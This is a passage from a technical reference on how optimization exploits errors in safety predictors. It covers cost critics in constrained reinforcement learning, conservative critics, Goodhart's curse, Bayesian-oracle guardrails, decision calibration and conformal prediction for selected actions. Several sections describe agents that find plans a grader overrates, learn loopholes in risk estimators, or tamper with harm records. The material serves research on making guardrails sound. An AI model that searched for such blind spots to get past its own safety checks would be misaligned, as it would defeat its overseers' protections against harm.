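A test on random plans would give the same result for every row of the table, since the predictor catches 99% of harmful plans in each. To reduce the risk to 1% in the worst case with 10,000 plans, the predictor could miss no more than one harmful plan in 10,000.

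The result also depends on the misses being independent. If all the misses would come from a single blind spot that hides all 100 harmful plans, and there is a 1% chance that this blind spot exists, the chance that any harmful plan gets through is also 1%.

### How a cost critic comes to underestimate cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, its cost, below a limit. The cost might be the number of collisions. A *cost critic* is a learned predictor of the total cost that follows an action. It usually multiplies later costs by a discount factor γ < 1 for each step of delay.

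Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that agents often break their limits during training because their critics underestimate cost. A critic learns partly from its own predictions. When the agent is over its limit and trying to reduce cost, some algorithms move the critic's estimate for each action towards this target:

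cost of this step + γ × lowest estimated future cost among the next actions

Taking the lowest estimate favours actions whose harm the critic has underestimated. Suppose every action causes 1 unit of harm at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the true discounted total is 10. The agent chooses among three actions, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the three estimates is then too low by 0.85 on average, as with the three worthless candidates. That shortfall enters the target for the previous step, where taking another minimum adds to it. If the errors stay this large, the estimate settles at about 2.35 instead of 10.

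Many algorithms train a separate policy network instead of comparing every action. Training moves the policy towards actions with low estimated costs, so it can also favour actions whose costs are underestimated. In their argument for this case, Gao and colleagues assume that the critic, which estimates cost, does not start out overestimating it.

They also measured the bias in two standard algorithms by comparing the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. Both critics consistently underestimated cost during training. An action with a high reward and a high cost can then appear to be within the limit, so the agent takes it.

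### Critics that err on the side of caution

An early remedy was to make the critic overestimate harm on purpose. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. Their training method raises the estimates for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Conservative objective models do the reverse, because their dangerous errors are predictions that are too high.

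Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated probability of failure. This is best-of-N selection on predicted safety, so the deliberate overestimate has to offset the underestimate that selection causes. In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It could not eliminate them, because the critic learns to predict failure from the agent's own failures.

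Overestimating cost everywhere can make an agent too timid to learn, so Gao and colleagues raise the estimate mainly near known dangers. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. It then adds an extra cost to each new state, and this extra cost is larger when the state is more similar to the ten nearest stored states. MICE also compares the critic's estimates with the costs the current policy actually incurs. It increases the weight on the extra cost if the critic has been underestimating and reduces it if the critic has been overestimating.

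Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks. In four navigation tasks, it exceeded the cost limit much less than earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In four running tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. An earlier method earned more reward on one running task but exceeded the cost limit. The bias of MICE's critic moved close to zero.

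A simple safety margin did not work as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agent earned less reward, and it broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3.

MICE relies on observed outcomes, including unsafe ones. Gao and colleagues note that collecting unsafe examples is prohibitively expensive in areas such as self-driving cars, and suggest building the memory from existing records instead. But an agent that never observes how much harm its own choices cause could not adjust the weight in the same way.

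In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train an agent entirely on recorded data. They estimate harm pessimistically and penalize the agent's policy for departing from the policy that produced the data.

One way to make a pessimistic estimate is to train an ensemble of critics and take an upper bound, such as their average plus two standard deviations. If five critics predict harm of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26, the average is 22, which is within a limit of 25. The upper bound is about 28, so the agent would reject the action. The upper bound protects the agent only where the critics' predictions differ. Fu and Levine's experiment with 32 networks showed that models can make similar predictions far from the data and still be wrong.

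Staying close to the old policy gives some protection even if the critic is wrong. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how much the new policy's expected cost can exceed the old one's, and this bound shrinks as the two policies become more alike. However, it includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so it is informative only if the policies are almost identical.

### Goodhart's curse

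Alignment researchers use the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The idea is that an agent optimizing a proxy for human values will tend to find the places where the proxy is too favourable, even if it does not intend to exploit them. A more powerful agent searches more options, so it can find smaller flaws.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards based on the agent's own uncertainty. If an agent avoids any plan when it is unsure whether people would approve, its search favours plans about which it is wrongly confident. Learning more could make this worse. If the developers defined human approval slightly wrongly, the agent's early uncertainty might keep it away from the worst plans. Later it could become certain about what the definition implies and lose that protection, even though the definition was still wrong.

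An agent made uncertain enough never to overlook a danger might be too cautious to do anything. Its developers would then be tempted to relax this caution in cases that seem safe, and the agent's search could favor actions that they wrongly consider safe.

Searching harder still helps when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true goal. The curse is most worrying when dangerous options are also attractive and the agent can search a great many of them.

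### Should an agent search for highly rated plans at all?

Some alignment researchers conclude that it is a mistake to design systems in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. A bad plan that the grader mistakenly scores highly serves that aim as well as a good plan. The grader therefore has to correctly judge every plan the actor might find, and the two parts work against each other.

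A pupil who wants to learn and a pupil who wants only high marks may behave alike while the teacher is hard to fool. If they become cleverer than the teacher, the first will keep studying, but the second may find an easier way to get marks. On this view, developers should build agents that pursue the outcome itself rather than a high evaluation of it.

Such an agent could still evaluate plans. A person who compares three routes to work and takes the one that seems quickest is not searching for whatever route would produce the most optimistic estimate. A reflective agent would also consider the likely results of its method of choosing. It would foresee that an unlimited search for the highest score would probably find a plan whose score is wrong, so it would search more narrowly.

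Critics raise several objections:

- Searching for highly rated plans may be too useful to give up. If so, other developers will build agents that do it, and researchers still need to find out how to make it safe.
- An agent that considers only some plans still picks the one it rates highest among them. People consider few plans and still fall for scams and harmful ideologies, some of which began as sincere attempts to answer hard questions.
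- Nobody knows how to reliably make an agent care about an outcome and not about evaluations of it.
- Choosing less sharply, by giving better-rated plans a higher probability instead of always taking the top one, makes little difference if one mistaken rating is far above the rest.

Defenders reply that many human errors of this kind come from deliberate deception by other people, whereas a reflective agent would try to avoid ideas that might fool it. Such caution makes these errors less likely but does not rule them out.

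The filter example partly supports both sides. Considering 100 plans instead of 10,000 reduces the worst-case risk from 63% to 1% with the same predictor, but it also makes the agent less likely to find an exceptionally good plan. To decide how many plans to consider, the agent needs to know how often its predictor is wrong, and it could be wrong about that too. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options, involve a similar trade-off.

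### A guardrail that consults many theories

Another approach is to make the estimate of harm cautious enough to cover every action at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world, where one member is right but nobody knows which. If the committee goes by its average opinion, it may ignore the member who correctly predicts harm, but it can't underestimate the harm if it goes by its most worried member.

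In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a *prior* weight, which is its plausibility before any data are observed. Theories that predict the data well gain weight, and the updated weights are called *posterior* weights. The guardrail ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory predicts a probability of harm above the limit.

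Suppose three theories assess the same action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.9%. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 2%. If α is 0.004, it also keeps C and estimates the risk at 60%. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail blocks the action only when α is 0.004.

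Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates any action's true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 10%, α must be below 0.005 for this guarantee to hold with at least 95% probability.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. This inverse does not increase on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory always has more than δ times its prior weight, which is enough for the guardrail to keep it. The highest harm estimate among the theories the guardrail keeps is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

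The guarantee holds for all actions at once, so it also holds for whichever action an optimizer selects. In the filter example, every harmful plan was another chance for the predictor to make a mistake. Here the guarantee fails only if the guardrail drops the true theory, and considering more plans does not make that more likely.

### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so the agent had 1,024 combinations to consider. The machine exploded if a reward was above a certain level, which made the most rewarding arms the most dangerous.

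With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. Every combination had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005.

When α was large, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the theory required, but it usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The overestimates came mostly from safer actions, so the overall rate of overestimation was a poor measure of how the guardrail performed on the dangerous actions, which mattered most.

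Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the theories the guardrail considers include the true one, with a prior weight above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the proposal, points out that the bound guarantees nothing without this condition. It argues that the condition is also hard to check independently, because a developer would need to know that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish.

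Bengio and colleagues note that even if the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior can still converge on the theories closest to the truth when the data are independent and come from a fixed source. The bound can still fail, because a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and be wrong about a rare harm.

Records of harm can also be wrong. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both theories. It can then treat tampering with the records as harmful and try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

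The proof also assumes exact posterior weights, which are usually impossible to compute for realistic problems. A practical guardrail would estimate them with a neural network, and the network's errors could differ from action to action, which would bring back the problem in the filter example. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

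### Leaving room for estimation error

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate posterior probabilities, with no reward for what happens as a result of its answers. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an output would increase the chance of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold.

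The threshold is strict to allow for errors in the estimate. Suppose developers will accept a 1% probability of harm and the predictor's error is at most 0.3 percentage points. The guardrail should then block anything with a predicted probability above 0.7%.

This margin works only where the limit on the error holds. Bengio and colleagues guarantee accuracy for most queries but not all, and acknowledge that the predictor may be overconfident on rare ones. If each query independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error larger than the margin, an agent that checks 10,000 plans has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such error. Whether the agent acts on that error depends, as before, on whether the plan is harmful and how valuable it appears.

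The guardrail measures the increase in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Small increases can add up. If 1,000 outputs each raised the log-odds by 0.01 and these increases added together, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They say developers must check or assume that even an ideal predictor would keep the system within that limit.

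Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would exceed that overall limit. This probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues expect both numbers to be small. To be dangerous, a predictor would need to make many coordinated errors, each understating the harm of a different output, and nothing in its training rewards such a pattern. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 mistakes for each user. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and neither number in the theorem can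 be computed directly in practice.

The argument is much weaker when a separate agent searches for plans. The predictor's mistakes then don't have to be coordinated to be dangerous, because the search can find a single plan whose harm the predictor has missed. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of case from the theorem. They also exclude adversarial queries, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and the safety of agents built around the predictor.

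## Can predictions be calibrated to the choices the agent will make?

Predictions can be calibrated to the agent's choices, within limits. A developer can test and correct them on the cases in which the agent chooses each action, rather than on ordinary cases. The agent can then predict its own average results correctly, with far less data than full calibration needs. But the correction covers only the selection rules that the developer checked. Most of the theory also assumes that the agent eventually learns how every action would have turned out, including the ones it did not take.

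### Two actions worth nothing

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and a separate fair coin toss sets each estimate to +1 or −1. Both estimates are unbiased. The agent picks the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. At least one estimate is +1 with probability 3/4, so the chosen action's estimate averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

A test of the first action's estimates over all cases would find no bias, because the errors cancel out. The estimates average +0.5 when the agent picks that action and −0.5 when it doesn't. To find the problem, a tester has to look separately at the cases where the agent picks the action.

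### Decision calibration

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) bases a definition on this idea. The predictor gives a probability to each possible outcome, such as the seven skin conditions that a photograph of a lesion might show. A *loss function* measures how bad each action is under each outcome. A hospital might assign a loss of 10 to leaving a melanoma untreated and a loss of 1 to treating a harmless mole. The hospital then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the predicted probabilities.

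Take a set of loss functions. Each one has its own decision rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest predicted loss. A predictor is *decision calibrated* for the set if, for every loss function ℓ in the set and every decision rule d that belongs to a loss function in the set:

average predicted loss of d, measured by ℓ = average true loss of d, measured by ℓ

The hospital can compute the left side before it sees any outcomes. The right side is the loss it will actually incur.

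Decision calibration gives the hospital two guarantees. It can predict its average loss in advance, which helps if outcomes arrive late or never. It also can't do better on average by following any other rule in the set, because:

true loss of its own rule = predicted loss of its own rule ≤ predicted loss of the other rule = true loss of the other rule

The two equalities come from the definition. The middle step holds because the hospital's own rule picks the lowest predicted loss in every case.

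### Checking the cases behind each choice

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for the set of all loss functions with a given number of actions, predictions are decision-calibrated exactly when they are unbiased within each group of cases where the agent chooses the same action. For a hospital deciding whom to treat, the average predicted probability of each condition must match the share of patients who have it, both among the patients it treats and among those it doesn't. If untreated patients have an average predicted melanoma risk of 2% but 5% of them have melanoma, the hospital will underestimate the expected loss from not treating them. Other loss functions would divide the patients differently, and the predictions must be unbiased within those groups too.

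Full calibration requires that, among the cases given the same list of probabilities, outcomes occur at exactly those rates. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven conditions and about 20 million for 20. Calibrating to the choices of a hospital with one loss function and two actions requires checking only two groups of cases, one for each action.

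Many developers check only whether the probability of the most likely outcome is right. Zhao and colleagues show that this check is decision calibration for an agent that can either name an outcome or answer "I don't know". A predictor can pass it and still mislead a hospital that is choosing treatments.

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a related requirement that predictions be calibrated within each of many groups of inputs, which may overlap. If a multicalibrated predictor gives some patients over 60 a risk of 10%, 10% of those patients must have the disease. Multicalibration on easy and hard prompts would rule out the earlier example, in which a score of 0.9 meant a right answer on one group and a wrong answer on the other.

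*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) treats multicalibration and decision calibration as versions of one requirement. The developer lists events, which can depend on the input and the prediction, and the predictions must be unbiased on each one. For multicalibration, a typical event is "the patient is over 60 and the prediction is 10%". For decision calibration, it is "the agent chooses action a". The developer can also combine the two kinds of event, as in "the patient is over 60 and the agent chooses action a", so that the guarantees hold within each group.

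### How the correction works

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm starts with any predictor and a calibration set. It works as follows:

1. For the loss functions in the set, work out which action the agent would choose in each case.
2. Find the loss function whose choices divide the cases into the most biased groups.
3. If the total bias is below a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, shift the predictions in each group by that group's average error.
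5. Work out the agent's choices again from the new predictions, and repeat.

The last step is necessary because a correction can change what the agent chooses. The coin example shows this with a single decision rule. The chosen action's estimate is 0.5 too high on average and the other action's is 0.5 too low, so the first round subtracts 0.5 from one and adds 0.5 to the other. When both estimates were +1, they become 0.5 and 1.5. The agent now switches to the other action, whose estimate is worse than before. Each cell below gives the estimate of the action that the agent would now choose, followed by the estimate of the other action:

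| Share of cases | Original | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1, +1 | +1.5, +0.5 | +1, +1 |
| 1/2 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |
| 1/4 | −1, −1 | −0.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |
| Average for the chosen action | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first round reduces the squared error but not the bias. This drop in squared error is why the algorithm always stops. Shifting a group's predictions by its average error lowers the mean squared error by the group's share of cases times the square of the shift. If the total bias is above ε and there are K actions, the reductions in a round add up to at least ε²/K. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε².

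The falling error also means that the algorithm does not achieve calibration by making its predictions less informative, as it would if it always predicted the overall average.

### How much data the correction needs

Zhao and colleagues' bound on the data needed to check a predictor against every loss function with K actions and C possible outcomes is proportional to K³C²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is far less data than full calibration requires when there are many outcomes. But the bound grows with the cube of the number of actions, so going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies it by a million.

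Calibration takes less data if the developer knows which loss functions matter. In Noarov and colleagues' method, the bound on the average error for an event that has occurred n times is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. Serving 100 known decision makers therefore takes little more data than serving one. However, the method still needs cases of each action. The bound is about ten times as large for an action the agent has chosen 100 times as for one it has chosen 10,000 times.

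Zhao and colleagues tested their correction on a neural network that classified images of skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. They used a loss function based on medical knowledge. Without the correction, a hospital deciding whether to treat would usually have incurred a much larger loss than it predicted. With the correction, the predicted and true losses almost matched.

They also tested 500 loss functions made of random numbers, each with three actions. The correction took about five rounds. It reduced both the average and the largest gap between predicted and true loss more than an existing recalibration method did. The true loss itself fell only slightly, so the hospital would mainly have gained a better forecast of its results, not better decisions. With five actions, the correction began to overfit the calibration set sooner. On photographs from ImageNet, the gains were smaller with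 1,000 classes than with 10, even though the researchers used 40,000 images for the correction.

### Predicting one round at a time

The correction algorithm assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Noarov and colleagues drop this assumption. In each round, a forecaster predicts a list of numbers, such as the payoff of every action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted payoff, and then both see the true numbers. An adversary can choose the true payoffs based on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

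For each event and each number on the list, the forecaster keeps one weight for a bias toward predicting too high and another for a bias toward predicting too low. Biases that have built up get more weight. The forecaster then draws its next prediction at random from a distribution that keeps the weighted bias from growing much, whatever the adversary does. If it could see the outcome first, it could predict that outcome and add no bias. By the minimax theorem, a suitable random choice does almost as well without seeing the outcome.

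If the events are "the agent chooses action a", the agent ends up with almost no *swap regret*, meaning that it could not have done noticeably better by replacing one action with another every time it chose the first. Over the rounds in which it chose a over b, the predicted payoffs of both actions are nearly unbiased, and a had the higher prediction in every round. So a's true average payoff over those rounds must be at least as high as b's, apart from a small error. With n actions and t rounds, the average swap regret is at most about √(n/t), times a logarithmic factor.

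Agents that plan face a harder problem, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Noarov and colleagues note that in general no method can give a useful guarantee for each of exponentially many actions without an exponential amount of data. They avoid this problem when a plan's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of its parts. For example, a network of 30 roads has up to a billion possible sets of roads, but a forecaster that predicts the delay on each road needs only 30 events, one for each road the chosen route might include. If the forecaster is unbiased on all 30, the predicted delay for the chosen route is right on average. The agent also does about as well as it would have on the best fixed route, which is a weaker guarantee than no swap regret. This approach doesn't help when the parts of a plan interact, as when two steps that are safe separately are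 dangerous together.

### Losses that depend on more than the average

These results require the loss to be linear in what the predictor predicts. This always holds when it predicts the probability of every outcome, because expected loss is linear in those probabilities. It can fail when the predictor gives only an average. For example, an investor who would be ruined by losing half the money needs to know how likely that loss is as well as the average return, because two investments with the same average return can carry different risks of ruin.

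One solution is to predict more features of the outcome, such as the chance that the return falls below each of many levels, until the loss is linear in those features. But this can take a huge or even infinite number of features. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the agent always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss, the number of samples needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features, even with only two actions.

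Their proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose there are a million features and a million equally common predictions, and consider two worlds in which every outcome misses its prediction by a small amount. In the first world, the direction of the miss is random each time, so the predictor is calibrated. In the second, the direction is fixed for each prediction. For some loss function, the agent then chooses one action on exactly the predictions that err in one direction, so the predictor is not decision calibrated. A tester can distinguish the two worlds only by seeing the same prediction twice, and the chance of that reaches 50% after about 1,200 samples.

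The bound applies to checking a predictor, not to producing one, since always predicting the average would pass. But the existing correction algorithms with proven guarantees all rely on such a check. Tang and colleagues avoid the bound by making the agent's choice less sharp:

probability of choosing an action ∝ e^(−β × predicted loss)

The agent nearly always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss when β is large, but often takes others when β is small. A tiny change in a prediction now causes only a small change in its behaviour, so no loss function can single out an arbitrary set of predictions. The number of samples needed for the correction is then roughly proportional to 1/ε⁴, regardless of the number of features.

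The guarantee that no other rule does better weakens by (ln K + 1)/β, where K is the number of actions. With 1,000 actions and losses between 0 and 1, this is 0.79 when β is 10, which makes the guarantee almost useless, and 0.08 when β is 100. But raising β from 10 to 100 multiplies Tang and colleagues' bound on the data needed for the check by 10,000, because the bound grows with the fourth power of β.

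### What the guarantees leave out

Decision calibration concerns averages, so a hospital's forecast for its untreated patients can be right overall but too low for some and too high for others. A doctor who also examines the patient may do better than any rule based on the predictions alone. An agent that needs to limit how often things go badly, not just know the average, can use prediction sets instead.

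The theory also assumes that the loss function is known. If the hospital assigns a missed melanoma a loss of 10 when it should be 100, its forecast can be perfectly accurate and still badly understate the harm.

Most of this work also assumes that the agent's choice does not affect the predicted outcome. A hospital's decision does not change whether a lesion is a melanoma, for example, and Simeone (2026) states explicitly in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that the agent cannot modify its environment. But a navigation app that predicts an empty road and sends thousands of drivers there makes its own prediction wrong. Noarov and colleagues allow outcomes to respond to earlier predictions, but not to the one the forecaster has just drawn.

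### When the agent sees only what it chose

Many agents never find out what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.7, but the predictor gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The agent chooses A, sees an average of 0.5, and corrects its prediction for A to 0.5. That is still above its prediction for B, so it never tries B. The first guarantee of decision calibration now holds, because the agent forecasts its own results correctly, but the second fails, because the agent gets 0.2 less each time than B would give.

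*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) studies language models that learn from records of this kind. Its models take the action with the highest predicted outcome, like the policies that Bastani and colleagues studied. The paper cites a comparison on more than 500 datasets, in which a learner that always took the action it predicted to be best was competitive with other methods. This may be because different cases led it to try different actions anyway. An agent whose predictions always favour the same action would have to try others deliberately, which is risky if some of them are harmful.

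### A new selection rule needs new calibration

A correction for one set of choices can fail when the agent gets another option. In the coin example, both estimates are still +1 in a quarter of cases after the correction. Suppose that acting now reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5, and that it can decline to act. It will act only when both estimates are +1, expecting to gain 0.5 each time, but will lose 0.5 instead. The correction made each action's estimates unbiased over all the cases in which the agent picked that action, but not over the smaller group in which it now acts.

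Searching more candidates has a similar effect. In the example where 0.1% of candidates score 0.99 and are worth 0, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates overestimates its choice by about 0.1. A developer could measure this gap and subtract it. If the agent then picks from 1,000 candidates, its corrected prediction averages about 0.7 but the true value averages 0.18, even though the predictor and the source of candidates are the same. To correct the new gap, the developer would have to measure outcomes for candidates that the agent picked from 1,000.

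## Can conformal prediction cover the actions an optimizer selects?

Conformal prediction can cover the actions an optimizer selects if it accounts for how they were selected. The standard method gives predictions a margin of error that holds for a chosen share of ordinary cases, such as 90%, but that share can be far lower among selected cases. Researchers have corrected the method for choices from a fixed pool, newly designed candidates and agents that learn over several rounds. A method from 2026 also uses recorded data to decide how far an agent may depart from a safe policy, but it limits only the average harm.

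### How split conformal prediction works

*Split conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any predictor. An analyst trains the predictor on part of the data and measures its errors on a calibration set. Suppose a predictor of house prices is off by these amounts on nine held-out sales, in thousands of dollars:

1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 20

For 80% coverage, the analyst uses the eighth smallest error, which is $12,000. If the predictor values a new house at $300,000, the interval runs from $288,000 to $312,000. In general, with n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the analyst takes the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If that rank is above n, the interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least nine calibration cases.

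This works because, if the new house and the other nine are exchangeable, the new house's unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors. The interval misses only if that error ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time.

The proof assumes nothing about the predictor. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) points out that coverage holds even if the predictor fits the data extremely poorly. A poor predictor produces wide intervals.

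The coverage proof for conformal prediction uses exchangeability at one step, to show that a new error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. If an agent searches many houses and buys the one that seems most underpriced, the predictor has probably overestimated its value, so the error for that house is more likely to rank near the top.

### Coverage falls among selected candidates

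The worthless candidates from the start of this reference show how large the effect can be. Their errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so with a large calibration set, a 90% interval extends about 1.645 either side of the estimate. If the agent picks the candidate with the highest estimate, the interval contains the true value of zero this often:

| Candidates | Coverage for the chosen one |
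|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The intervals still cover 90% of all the candidates.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe an earlier drug discovery analysis that built prediction sets for whether compounds were active, with a nominal error rate of 1%. Among the promising compounds, whose sets contained only "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong.

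### Choosing from a fixed pool

Jin and Ren aim for *selection-conditional coverage*, which means the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time among the cases the agent selects. Their method calibrates only on cases the agent would have selected.

Suppose a chemist has measured the activity of 1,000 compounds and picks the one with the highest predicted activity from ten new compounds. The chemist then finds the measured compounds that would have been picked in its place, which are those with higher predictions than the other nine. These form the *reference set*, and the chemist calculates an interval for the chosen compound's activity from their prediction errors alone. The chosen compound and the reference compounds come from the same source and all have higher predictions than the same nine compounds, so they are exchangeable.

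The method uses old measurements of ordinary compounds, whereas Ma and Zhao's audit needs new measurements of a surrogate's picks. But it needs many old measurements if the agent searches widely. A measured compound enters the reference set only if it beats the second-best of the ten new ones. The chance is 2 in 11, so the set has about 180 members on average. If the chemist picks from 1,000 new compounds, the chance falls to 2 in 1,001, the set has about two members on average, and the 90% interval is almost always infinite. Reaching an average of nine members, the minimum for a finite 90% interval, would take about 4,500 measured compounds.

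The method works for any selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases, even a complicated one such as choosing the best set of compounds within a budget. If the rule also uses the calibration outcomes, the chemist has to repeat the check for every possible outcome of the new compound.

Jin and Ren contrast their goal with controlling the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. This share counts as zero when the agent selects nothing. If an agent considers a single case and selects it 5% of the time, its false coverage rate is only 5% even if the interval misses every time the case is selected.

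### Designs from a model trained on the same data

An agent that creates new designs draws them from a different distribution than its data. The simplest case is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes stays the same. The standard remedy is to weight each calibration case by the likelihood ratio of its input under the new distribution relative to the old one.

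Suppose a third of houses are large, but two-thirds of the houses an agent buys are large. Large houses then have a weight of 2 and small ones a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that the three largest errors in the earlier list, 9, 12 and 20, come from large houses. If the new house is large, the six small houses have a total weight of 3, the three large ones have 6 and the new one has 2, which adds up to 11. The interval must include errors with at least 80% of this weight, which is 8.8. Errors up to 12 have a weight of 7 and errors up to 20 have a weight of 9, so the margin grows from 12 to 20. For 90% coverage the interval would be infinite, because the new house has 18% of the weight and the known errors have only the other 82%.

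If the design comes from a model trained on the same data, it also depends on the errors in those data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this *feedback covariate shift* in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their method weights each training example based on how likely the model would have been to propose that example if the model had been trained on the new design in its place.

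To calculate an example's weight, the engineer removes it from the data, adds the new design with a guessed outcome, and retrains the model. The weight is the probability that the retrained model would propose the removed example, divided by that example's probability in the original data. The engineer repeats this for every example and every guessed outcome. For some simple models, a shortcut avoids retraining for each guess. With plenty of data, the engineer can instead keep a separate calibration set and use the ordinary weights.

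Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting sets have the promised coverage, as long as the agent proposes only designs that could have appeared in the data. This condition excludes the unequal-legged robots that gradient ascent found earlier, because every robot in the data had equal legs.

"Conformal prediction under feedback covariate shift for biomolecular design" tested its method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. Each trial trained a model on 96 to 384 variants, then drew a new one at random, favouring those with high predicted brightness. For blue fluorescence, prediction sets with a 90% coverage target contained the true brightness at most 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than necessary. But when the search strongly favoured high predictions and training data were scarce, many sets spanned the whole range of brightness.

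A second test, on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, used a neural network trained on millions of sequences. Coverage stayed close to 90% no matter how strongly the search favoured high predictions. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the sets were infinite, which correctly indicates that the data cannot support a prediction.

### Agents that learn over several rounds

Many agents test a design, retrain on the result and propose another, so each design depends on all the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the coverage guarantee to this setting.

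Suppose an analyst knows the values of all the data points, including the newest, but not their order. Each point's weight is the probability that it came last. If the data are exchangeable, every order is equally likely and every point gets the same weight, which gives ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, the analyst calculates each point's weight by adding up the probabilities of all the orders in which it comes last. This method is valid for any joint distribution with a density, but even ten points have 3.6 million orders.

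When an agent chooses the inputs, the relation between designs and outcomes is the same in every order, so it cancels out of the calculation. Only the agent's own probabilities of proposing each design remain, and the agent can compute these. The amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of rounds, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using only the last few rounds, which gives up the formal guarantee.

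In the protein experiments, the approximation kept coverage at or above the target for five rounds with a simple model and ten with a neural network, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method fell below the target. The approximation also kept coverage at or above the target for 70 rounds in a task where the agent chose which data to label. The neural network's intervals were occasionally infinite.

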